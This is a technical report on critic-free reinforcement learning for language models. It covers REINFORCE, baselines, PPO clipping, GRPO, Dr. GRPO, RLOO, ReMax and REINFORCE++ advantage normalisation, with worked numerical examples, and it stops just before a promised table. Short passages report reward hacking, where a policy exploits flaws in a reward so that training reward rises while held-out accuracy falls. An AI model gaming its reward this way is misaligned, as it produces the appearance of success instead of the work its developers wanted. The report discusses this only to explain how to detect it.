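# Critic-free reinforcement learning for language models: REINFORCE++, noisy rewards and unstable training in small models

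## Background on rewards, baselines and policy updates

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Older methods train another network, the critic, alongside the model to predict the scores. Critic-free methods omit the critic, which saves memory and removes a possible source of failure, but the learning signal must then come from the scores alone.

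A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x. In each round of training, the policy generates one or more answers, called *rollouts*, for each prompt in a batch. Each rollout gets a numerical *reward*, and the optimiser uses these rewards to update the model's weights. The next round uses new rollouts from the updated policy.

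### Where the reward comes from

One source of reward is a learned model of human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A *reward model* r is then trained on those pairs with the loss −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where x is the prompt, y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer y₊ is 50 per cent; if y₊ scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

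The other source is a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known result or by running code against tests. Training on these marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a 0-or-1 mark is usually less noisy than a learned score, but that 1s may be rare on hard prompts, so the difficulty shifts from estimating what people like to finding any right answer at all. Verifiers can still reject right answers and accept wrong ones, and the policy trains on those marks too.

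### The REINFORCE gradient

For one prompt, the quantity to raise is the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible answers y. Its gradient with respect to the weights is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many answers, and nobody can estimate it by sampling as it stands, because ∇π(y) is not a probability. The way out is an identity from the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which puts a probability back in front:

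∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E{ R(y) ∇log π(y) }

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the policy. To estimate it, we sample answers, compute for each the direction in weight space that would make it more probable, multiply by the answer's reward, and average the results. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and here every token's term is multiplied by the same reward. This means that a mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly gets the same multiplier as the step that corrected it.

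*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presents the method, REINFORCE. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus some reference value, and the eligibility is ∇log π. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, but a single update computed from a few sampled answers can point in almost any direction.

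### Subtracting a baseline

The reference value is the *baseline*, b, and what remains after subtracting it is the *advantage*: how much better than the baseline the answer did. If b does not depend on which answer the policy happened to sample, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone:

E{ b ∇log π(y) } = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the sum is zero. The proof needs the condition on b because its first step moves b outside the sum, which is invalid if b depends on the sampled answer.

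A toy policy shows how subtracting a baseline helps. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ and chooses between two answers, giving the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. Let p = 0.25. A positive update increases θ, which makes the right answer more likely.

| Rewards (right / wrong) | Baseline | Update if the sample is right (25%) | Update if it is wrong (75%) | Mean update | Variance |
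|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 11 / 10 | 0 | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.1875 | 21.7 |
| 11 / 10 | 10.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

The mean update is the same in every row. With 0-or-1 rewards and no baseline, a wrong answer produces no update. Using the expected reward as the baseline gives a wrong answer a small update and cuts the variance by more than half. The third row shows the reward model whose scores are all 10 points too high. Without a baseline, three in four of its updates go in the wrong direction, and the mean is correct only because of rare, very large positive updates.

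Subtracting the average reward can lower the variance, but the algebra does not show that it always will. In the same toy example, with p at 0.9 and rewards of 1 and 0, the variance is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.058 with the expected reward as the baseline. For this policy, the average reward lowers the variance only while p is below two thirds, and the best baseline is 1 − p. Williams noted that the theorem gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, and that the case for using past rewards was a general belief about performance. The two-thirds figure does not carry over to real policies, which have billions of weights rather than one.

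### PPO and its critic

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the current policy differs from the one that generated the answers. The usual correction is to multiply the advantage by the *importance ratio* ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This reweights the old samples to approximate samples from the current policy. The correction works while ρ stays near 1 but becomes unreliable as ρ moves away from it.

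Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the method of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handles the drift by clipping. For each token with advantage A it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ inside the given range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token with positive advantage whose probability has gone from 0.10 to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, beyond 1.2, so the objective is flat there and the token contributes no further gradient. Had its probability dropped to 0.07 instead, the ratio would be 0.7 and the gradient would still be active, pulling the token back up. Negative advantages mirror this: the gradient vanishes once the token has become sufficiently less likely, and never when it has moved the wrong way. Clipping takes away the incentive to go further, which is weaker than a wall, since updates for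 other tokens change the same weights and can carry a clipped token along.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average was negative because of one task, a running two-legged "half cheetah". Those policies were tiny networks trained from scratch, which is a very different starting point from a pre-trained language model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained language models on learned rewards and found that clipping affected the loss less than 5 per cent of the time on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Their policies changed slowly between batches, so there is less reason to expect the same result in runs that reuse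 each batch more heavily.

PPO normally takes its baseline from a critic, a network V that reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. That gives each token its own baseline, and so its own advantage. The standard recipe is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, due to Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the critic's surprise at each step,

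δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where sₜ is the text before token t, rₜ is any reward paid at that token, and γ discounts later rewards (language-model training usually sets it to 1, meaning no discount). The advantage is then a fading sum of this surprise and all later ones, Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.2 before the third. The surprises are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 0, the advantages equal these surprises, so training makes the second token less likely purely because of the critic's prediction. With λ = 1, the sums telescope to the final reward minus the critic's prediction before each token, giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, so training makes all three tokens more likely. A low λ gives low variance but leaves the advantages fully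 exposed to the critic's mistakes, whereas at λ = 1 a bad critic only adds variance. A common setting for language models is 0.95, which here gives about 0.55, 0.26 and 0.8.

### Why people began to leave the critic out

For language models, the critic is usually another copy of the model. In *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training, Lambert calculates the memory needed for a model of 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy and the reward model take about 14 GB each, or 56 GB in total, before counting gradients, activations and optimiser state. The critic adds to that further memory too, because it is trained, as the policy is. If the critic's first predictions are poor, the advantages are noise, so some teams train the critic for a while before they start updating the policy.

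The critic's memory use might have been acceptable if the critic had clearly improved training. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether it did on models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1, which increased their reliance on the critic to reduce variance. They argue that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so the variance that critics were designed to reduce is mostly absent. RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt as its baseline, beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. These experiments used learned rewards and fairly short answers, so they provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning that receive a single reward at the end.

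GRPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt, then spread through work on mathematical reasoning. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise drops the critic to save computing and memory, and it scales the advantages over the whole training batch. Some later methods use a critic again.

### KL penalty, entropy and pass@k

Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch. It does nothing about slow drift over thousands of batches, and a policy that drifts far enough may find text that a reward model scores highly and no person would want. The *KL penalty* charges for that distance. It compares the policy with a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and replaces the reward by

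R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. With β = 0.05, an answer 55 times likelier under the policy than under the reference loses about 0.2 from its reward. Some methods put the penalty directly in the loss instead of the reward. Lambert reports in *Lecture 3* that RLVR runs often shrink or drop the penalty, on the reasoning that a reward that truly measures correctness gives the policy less to exploit. This reasoning depends on the verifier being accurate.

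*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, and is calculated as H = −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. People watch entropy as a sign of exploration, since a policy that always writes the same answer cannot find a better one, and Schulman and colleagues allowed for a bonus that rewards high entropy. The sign is imperfect because a model may have many ways of phrasing one wrong idea. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) mentions unstable optimisation and limits on how far the reward can rise as drawbacks of the classical remedies for low entropy.

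A more direct check on whether a model can still find correct answers is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10 per cent chance per attempt becomes 81 per cent over 16 attempts. Training can move pass@1 and pass@16 in opposite directions. For example, if a model's success rates on two problems are 30 and 10 per cent, its average pass@1 is 20 per cent and its average pass@16 is about 91 per cent. If training raises the first rate to 100 per cent and lowers the second to zero, both averages become 50 per cent, which is a large gain in pass@1 and a large loss in pass@16.

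### What counts as unstable

The term "unstable" is more useful when limited to training runs in which the reward collapses, accuracy on held-out problems falls and stays down, or KL divergence or answer length grows out of control. This definition excludes runs that only stop improving and runs that only have a jagged reward curve, although people sometimes call the latter unstable too.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of reward collapse. A run collapses at a given step if, within the next 50 gradient steps, the reward drops below half its value at that step and stays there for at least 10 consecutive steps. By this definition, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, collapsed at about step 160 on a question-answering dataset and about step 200 on a mathematical one. Gemma3-4B collapsed at about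 step 360 on the mathematical dataset. The researchers chose settings that were prone to collapse, so these results can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Held-out accuracy must be measured separately because training reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats that divergence as the defining sign of reward hacking, where the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both accuracy and length to identify collapse while training Qwen3-1.7B to reason more briefly. A run counted as collapsed once it averaged under about 500 reasoning tokens on a standard maths test and its accuracy stayed at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 steps. The untrained model scored 88.8 per cent with 5,553 tokens per answer. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds ended at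 84.4 per cent with 2,255 tokens and at 59.6 per cent with 591, so testing only one seed could have given either result.

Responses can also grow too long. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a comparison system's reward collapsed from about step 160 and its answers grew uncontrollably. For KL, Lambert describes a gradual rise to between 2 and 5 as healthy and anything above 10 as an explosion, but cautions that these numbers are illustrative and that thresholds vary by model and task. Hu and colleagues interpret a fast-rising KL in a GRPO run as the policy exploiting its reward model. That may well be right, but distance from the reference is not itself a fault, because a policy that learns a lot has to move away from it.

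The definition deliberately excludes entropy. *What Broke & Why* describes the common failure as a fall in entropy from 0.4 to below 0.05, with the model producing identical answers. YSS and colleagues saw entropy rise sharply as the reward collapsed in every setting they examined. Either change is a reason to look closer, but doesn't establish whether the run has failed.

In this report, a *small model* has up to about 4 billion parameters. This includes Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B from the runs above, but not the models in the Llama experiments. Researchers also call models with 7 to 9 billion parameters small, so the model size has to be given with each result. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a critic take about 3.4 GB for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Saving memory was the original reason for removing the critic,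 and that reason is weakest for small models.

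## Choosing a baseline from several answers to one prompt

Training without a critic still requires a baseline, and a single baseline for all prompts works badly when prompts score in different ranges. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on a learned reward, and the scores within one small batch ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. Part of that spread comes from the prompts, since good answers to a request for a short story and a question about the capital of New Zealand get different scores. The remedy is to compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

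### Four ways to compute the advantage

ReMax compares the sampled answer y with the *greedy* answer ŷ, the one the policy writes when it takes the most probable token at every step:

A = r(y) − r(ŷ)

The greedy answer does not depend on which y the policy sampled, so the baseline does not change the expected gradient. However, ReMax has to generate a second answer for each prompt. Li and colleagues put the time per step at two generations plus one backward pass (computing the gradient and updating the weights). PPO needs one generation and two backward passes, because it also trains a critic. ReMax is therefore faster per step only if a generation takes less time than a backward pass. In their runs on four GPUs, with samples of 512 tokens, ReMax finished an epoch in 1.8 hours and PPO in 2.9. PPO had to move its optimiser state off the GPUs to fit in memory; when ReMax did the same, it took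 2.0 hours. Generation tends to take a larger share of the time when answers are long, so the saving may not carry over to long reasoning.

The greedy baseline doesn't always reduce variance. In the toy policy from the previous section, where rewards are 1 and 0, the greedy answer is wrong when the right answer has probability 0.25, so the baseline is 0 and the variance stays the same. When that probability is 0.9, the baseline is 1 and the variance rises to 0.073, from 0.0009 without a baseline. Li and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two answers with positive rewards, the greedy baseline helps as long as the better answer has a probability of at most one half. They acknowledge that it can hurt later in training, but consider slow progress then tolerable because optimizing a learned reward too far causes overfitting anyway.

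RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and Ahmadian and colleagues compared with PPO, subtracts the average reward of the other k − 1 answers:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ rⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The policy samples the answers independently, so this baseline also keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. It requires k generations per prompt, but all k answers are used for training, whereas ReMax uses its greedy answer only to compute the baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO for that reason.

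GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also samples k answers. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_k)) / std(r₁, …, r_k)

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

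Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_k)

The group mean contains answer i's own reward, which breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline. This has little effect, because the RLOO advantage equals k/(k − 1) times the Dr. GRPO advantage. Dr. GRPO therefore shrinks every prompt's expected update by the same factor, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. A higher learning rate can't correct for dividing by the standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt.

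Dr. GRPO also removes the original GRPO loss's division by answer length. That division gives each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a wrong 100-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

### One batch through all four

Suppose the policy writes four answers to each of two prompts. On prompt A the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and on prompt B they are 1, 0, 0, 0. ReMax uses the greedy answer's reward as its baseline, so suppose also that the greedy answer is right on A and wrong on B.

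| Method | A, right answers | A, wrong answers | B, right answer | B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.67 | −0.67 | +1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

For a right answer to A, the other three rewards average one third, so RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For B, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. The standard deviation here divides by k, as in Hu and colleagues' analysis of GRPO. Some software divides by k − 1, which makes every GRPO advantage here 13 per cent smaller.

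ReMax learns only from answers whose reward differs from the greedy answer's reward, so it lowers the probability of the failures on A and raises the probability of the success on B. The other three methods use every answer in both groups.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

With 0-or-1 rewards, the effect of the division has a compact form. Let p be the fraction of right answers in the group and s = √(p(1 − p)) its standard deviation. Let g₊ be the average of ∇log π over the right answers and g₋ the average over the wrong ones. Averaging advantage times gradient over the group gives

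Dr. GRPO: s² (g₊ − g₋)  GRPO: s (g₊ − g₋)

For a given prompt, GRPO and Dr. GRPO update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses this identity to treat the methods as settings of a single parameter. DAPO, the third method, discards groups in which s is zero.

On the example batch, s is 0.5 for prompt A and 0.433 for prompt B, so prompt B gets 75 per cent of A's weight under Dr. GRPO and 87 per cent under GRPO. The gap widens with more lopsided groups. If one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. The prompt then gets 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO, compared with 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO.

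When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it raises the weight of nearly solved prompts as much as that of hard ones, though this is often described as extra weight on hard prompts only. A lone failure among eight answers gets an advantage of −2.65, equal in size to that of a lone success. In large groups, the division amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p for each prompt instead of the success rate p. On that scale, a rise from 1 to 5 per cent or from 95 to 99 per cent counts about three times as much as a rise from 48 to 52 per cent.

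Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, which it is if the goal is the highest average success rate. Someone who cares more about rare successes may want some of it, but the extra weight on prompts the policy nearly always solves is harder to justify. When only one answer in a group is marked correct, it is the one most worth checking, because it gets the largest advantage in the group even if the verifier made a mistake.

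### Groups that give no signal

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such *zero-variance groups* contribute nothing under RLOO or Dr. GRPO. GRPO's formula gives 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero. GRPO can still update the policy because its loss includes a KL penalty with its own gradient. ReMax can get a signal from four wrong answers if the greedy answer was right.

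If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the answers in a group of k are all correct or all wrong with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) sets out. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5, 43 per cent at p = 0.1 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. It is also 43 per cent at p = 0.9 and 92 per cent at p = 0.99, because the formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p.

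These zero-gradient groups don't bias RLOO, because its gradient estimate, averaged over all possible groups, still equals the true gradient, but they waste the time spent generating their answers. An all-wrong group shows that the policy is bad at the prompt, but a baseline computed from the same group subtracts that information away. A baseline computed from the whole batch, as in the basic form of REINFORCE++, would keep it.

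### Whether the advantage can explode

Hu and colleagues warn that when the answers to a prompt get similar scores, the standard deviation "approaches zero, causing the advantage to explode". This cannot happen when rewards are either 0 or 1. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is then either exactly zero, which gives no update, or at least 0.33, its value when one answer scores differently from the other seven.

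Whatever the rewards, no advantage can exceed √(k − 1) in size, which is 1.73 for four answers, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64. Suppose one reward differs from the group mean by d. The other k − 1 deviations must add up to −d, so their squares total at least d²/(k − 1). Adding d² and dividing by k gives a variance of at least d²/(k − 1). The advantage is d divided by the square root of the variance, so its size is at most √(k − 1).

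With continuous rewards, GRPO can inflate trivial differences between answers. If four answers score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as it would give to scores of 10, 5, 5 and 0. If the third decimal of a reward model is noise, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real difference. Dr. GRPO would give the top and bottom answers ±0.001 in the first case and ±5 in the second. This avoids the problem but lets prompts with a wide range of scores dominate the batch.

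The best experimental support for the warning comes from removing a different denominator, the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 128 prompts per step with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers per batch. On easy problems, mostly grade-school maths, nearly all answers soon got the same reward, and removing the standard deviation made training more stable and more accurate. On hard problems it made little difference. If the mean and the standard deviation both come from a batch that size, one wrong answer among 1,023 right ones gets an advantage of −32. The result is therefore a reason to watch for nearly unanimous batches, but much weaker evidence against dividing by the standard deviation within groups of eight.

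### Few or many answers per prompt

More answers per prompt make the baseline more accurate, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the RLOO advantage with k answers has variance σ²k/(k − 1). That is 2σ² for two answers, 1.33σ² for four and 1.14σ² for eight, and it never falls below σ². Beyond about eight answers, the main reason to use larger groups is to avoid ones in which every answer gets the same reward.

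With a fixed budget, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. Suppose there are 64 answers to spend on prompts that the policy solves 10 per cent of the time:

| Split of 64 answers | Chance that a group is unanimous | Expected groups with a signal | Expected answers in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts × 4 | 66% | 5.5 | 22 |
| 8 prompts × 8 | 43% | 4.6 | 36 |
| 2 prompts × 32 | 3% | 1.9 | 62 |

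Every split yields 6.4 right answers on average. Large groups waste fewer of the wrong answers, while small groups spread the right ones over more prompts. That spread matters because an update based on only two prompts may do little for the model's answers to other prompts.

Experiments have found different best group sizes. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) fixed the budget at 1,024 answers and tried groups of 4 to 128. Its theory predicts that the best size depends on the data and the model but not on the budget. This held only roughly on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the best size was mostly 64 but rose to 128 at larger budgets. The best size was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

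*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4 to 32 answers per problem on 7-billion-parameter models. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct problems, but they used eight times as many answers as groups of 4. For a fixed compute budget, small groups did better when the budget was low and large groups did better when it was high.

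Studies that raise the number of answers per prompt without holding the total number of answers fixed can't settle the question. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score on one task rose from 0.17 with eight answers to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. Some of that rise may come from more data. The learning rate is another confounder. In the *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* experiments, both the learning rate and the split between prompts and answers could change which prompt-selection method looked better.

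Many teams use about eight answers per prompt. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, cites the open model Olmo 3, whose developers used 64 prompts with eight answers each, and lists too small a batch among the most common mistakes with GRPO. Eight answers per prompt, with as many prompts as the budget allows, is a sensible start. If most groups that give no learning signal contain only wrong answers, and the policy does sometimes solve those prompts, larger groups are worth trying with the same total number of answers. If most contain only right answers, the prompts are too easy and extra answers would be wasted.

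The group size can also vary. In *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), the trainer draws a small pilot sample at chosen steps, uses it to estimate the best group size, and divides the fixed budget accordingly. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) varies the number of answers by question, on the grounds that eight for every question is too few for hard ones and too many for easy ones. Neither approach can help with a prompt the policy never solves, since every answer will be wrong whatever the group size.

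## How REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over the whole batch

A group baseline needs at least two answers to each prompt, and it gives no signal when those answers all get the same reward. The plain form of REINFORCE++ removes both limits by comparing every answer with the whole batch. A second form, REINFORCE++-baseline, subtracts the group mean and uses the batch only to scale the result. Hu and colleagues recommend the two forms for different tasks, but people often call both REINFORCE++.

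### The plain form

In each round, the policy writes k answers to every prompt, where k can be 1, and a verifier or reward model scores each answer. The trainer then gives token t the reward

rₜ = [t is the last token] · r(x, y) − β KLₜ, with KLₜ = log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) )

where yₜ is the token, sₜ is the text before it, and the bracket is 1 for the last token and 0 for all others. Every token carries a charge for its own distance from the reference model, and the answer's reward arrives at the end. A token's advantage is its own reward plus all the later ones:

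Aₜ = r(x, y) − β (KLₜ + KLₜ₊₁ + … + KL_T)

The sum excludes earlier tokens because choosing token t can't change them. Finally, the trainer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these advantages over the batch and replaces each Aₜ with (Aₜ − μ)/σ. It then uses the normalised advantages in PPO's clipped objective, usually for several gradient steps on smaller parts of the batch.

The KL penalty lowers the advantage more for earlier tokens than for later ones. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and KLₜ averages 0.05. With β at 0.01, which Hu used for general chat, the penalty lowers the first token's advantage by 0.5 and the last token's by almost nothing. With β at 0.001, the setting for mathematics, it lowers the first token's advantage by only 0.05.

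If β is zero, all tokens of an answer share one advantage. In the two-prompt batch from the previous section, the rewards were 1, 1, 0, 0 on prompt A and 1, 0, 0, 0 on prompt B. Three of the eight answers are right, so the batch mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. On either prompt, a right answer gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29 and a wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77.

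Hu and colleagues advise using rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 with the plain form. This doubles the gap between right and wrong answers, which halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. Halving β has the same effect. The normalisation can't be the reason for the advice, because it cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so −1 and 1 also give +1.29 and −0.77.

When every answer in a batch gets the same reward, subtracting the batch mean cancels the rewards, and only the KL penalties differ between tokens. Dividing by their standard deviation scales these differences up to ordinary size and cancels the penalty coefficient β. A batch of perfect answers therefore produces a full-sized update towards the reference model, however small β is.

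### What the batch mean ignores

The batch mean hardly depends on any single answer in a large batch, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient almost unchanged. It does add noise, because it ignores how hard each prompt is. For any answer in the example,

reward − 0.375 = (reward − group mean) + (group mean − 0.375)

The last bracket is +0.125 for every answer to A and −0.125 for every answer to B, which becomes ±0.26 after the division. This offset raises the probability of all four answers to A, including the wrong ones, and lowers the probability of all four answers to B. Its effect averages out to zero over many samples, by the same argument that allows any baseline, but it doesn't cancel within a single batch.

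A rough estimate of this effect assumes that right and wrong answers have gradients of about the same size. The noise then grows with the average squared advantage, which is p(1 − p) + (p − b)² for a prompt with success rate p and baseline b. At p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, using the prompt's own mean as the baseline gives 0.09, while a batch mean of 0.5 gives 0.25, nearly three times as much. The assumption fails for the toy policy with only two possible answers, where the batch mean would do better, but it is more plausible for a language model that can write thousands of different answers to a prompt.

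Learned rewards can make the offset much larger, so the best answer to a prompt with generally low scores may get a negative advantage.

Hu and colleagues ran into the problem on hard tasks, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. They left the plain form out of that comparison. Many answers were completely wrong, and they found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers in a batch are right. The plain form gives right answers an advantage of +4.36 and wrong ones −0.23, including every answer in a group that failed completely. Training then makes those answers less likely without any evidence about what should replace them. Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages in such a group zero. The previous section noted that a batch baseline preserves the fact that the policy is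 bad at a prompt, but that didn't help in this case.

In exchange, the plain form can spread a fixed number of answers over more prompts. OpenRLHF, the training library Hu and colleagues used, has an example script for an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 1,024 prompts and one answer to each. Hu and colleagues recommend the plain form where it is hard to get several scored answers from the same starting point, such as when a reward model scores individual steps of a solution.

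### Subtracting the group mean first

REINFORCE++-baseline begins with the group-centred reward, as Dr. GRPO does, and then divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch:

Ãᵢ = rᵢ − mean of its group, Âᵢ = Ãᵢ / std(all Ã in the batch)

In the example, the centred rewards are ±0.5 on A, and +0.75 and −0.25 on B. Their standard deviation is 0.468.

| Method | A, right answers | A, wrong answers | B, right answer | B, wrong answers |
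|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, plain | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | +1.07 | −1.07 | +1.60 | −0.53 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The REINFORCE++-baseline row is the Dr. GRPO row multiplied by 2.14. Within a batch, the two methods therefore give prompts the same relative weights, and neither has GRPO's extra weight on lopsided groups. The multiplier changes from batch to batch, so in practice REINFORCE++-baseline takes larger steps as the rewards become more uniform. Adam, the usual optimiser, partly cancels this difference because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients.

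The choice of standard deviation in the denominator affects the size of the advantages. According to a comparison of GRPO with the method of Hu and colleagues in the documentation of ms-swift, another training library, GRPO's batch-scaling option uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards. In the example, that is 0.484 instead of 0.468, because it also includes the difference between the two prompts' averages. The gap is small here, but if a reward model scored some prompts around −10 and others around 5, the raw standard deviation would mostly measure differences between prompts, and the advantages would shrink.

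Training libraries name the two forms inconsistently. In OpenRLHF, `reinforce` selects the plain form and `reinforce_baseline` selects the form with group means. In ByteDance's verl library, `reinforce_plus_plus` selects the plain form, but the same option in ms-swift selects the form with group means. Anyone comparing results for "REINFORCE++" has to check which form the experimenters ran.

### Three estimators for the KL penalty

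REINFORCE++-baseline also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term of the loss. That requires choosing an estimator of the divergence. With x = π_ref/π for a sampled token, the usual choices are

k1 = −log x, k2 = ½ (log x)², k3 = x − 1 − log x

When the samples come from the current policy, k1 and k3 are both correct on average as estimates of the KL divergence. k3 adds x − 1 to k1, a term that averages zero and keeps the estimate from going negative. Judged as an estimate, k2 looks like the worst choice because its average is wrong.

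When the estimator is used in a loss, though, its gradient matters. The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so adding k1 to the loss adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k2 is −log x · ∇log π, the same term that a policy-gradient method adds to the loss gradient when it subtracts log(π/π_ref) from the token's reward. Hu and colleagues choose k2 for this reason and call it unbiased. GRPO uses k3, whose gradient is (1 − x) ∇log π.

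The table gives the factor that multiplies ∇log π under each loss. A positive factor makes the token less likely.

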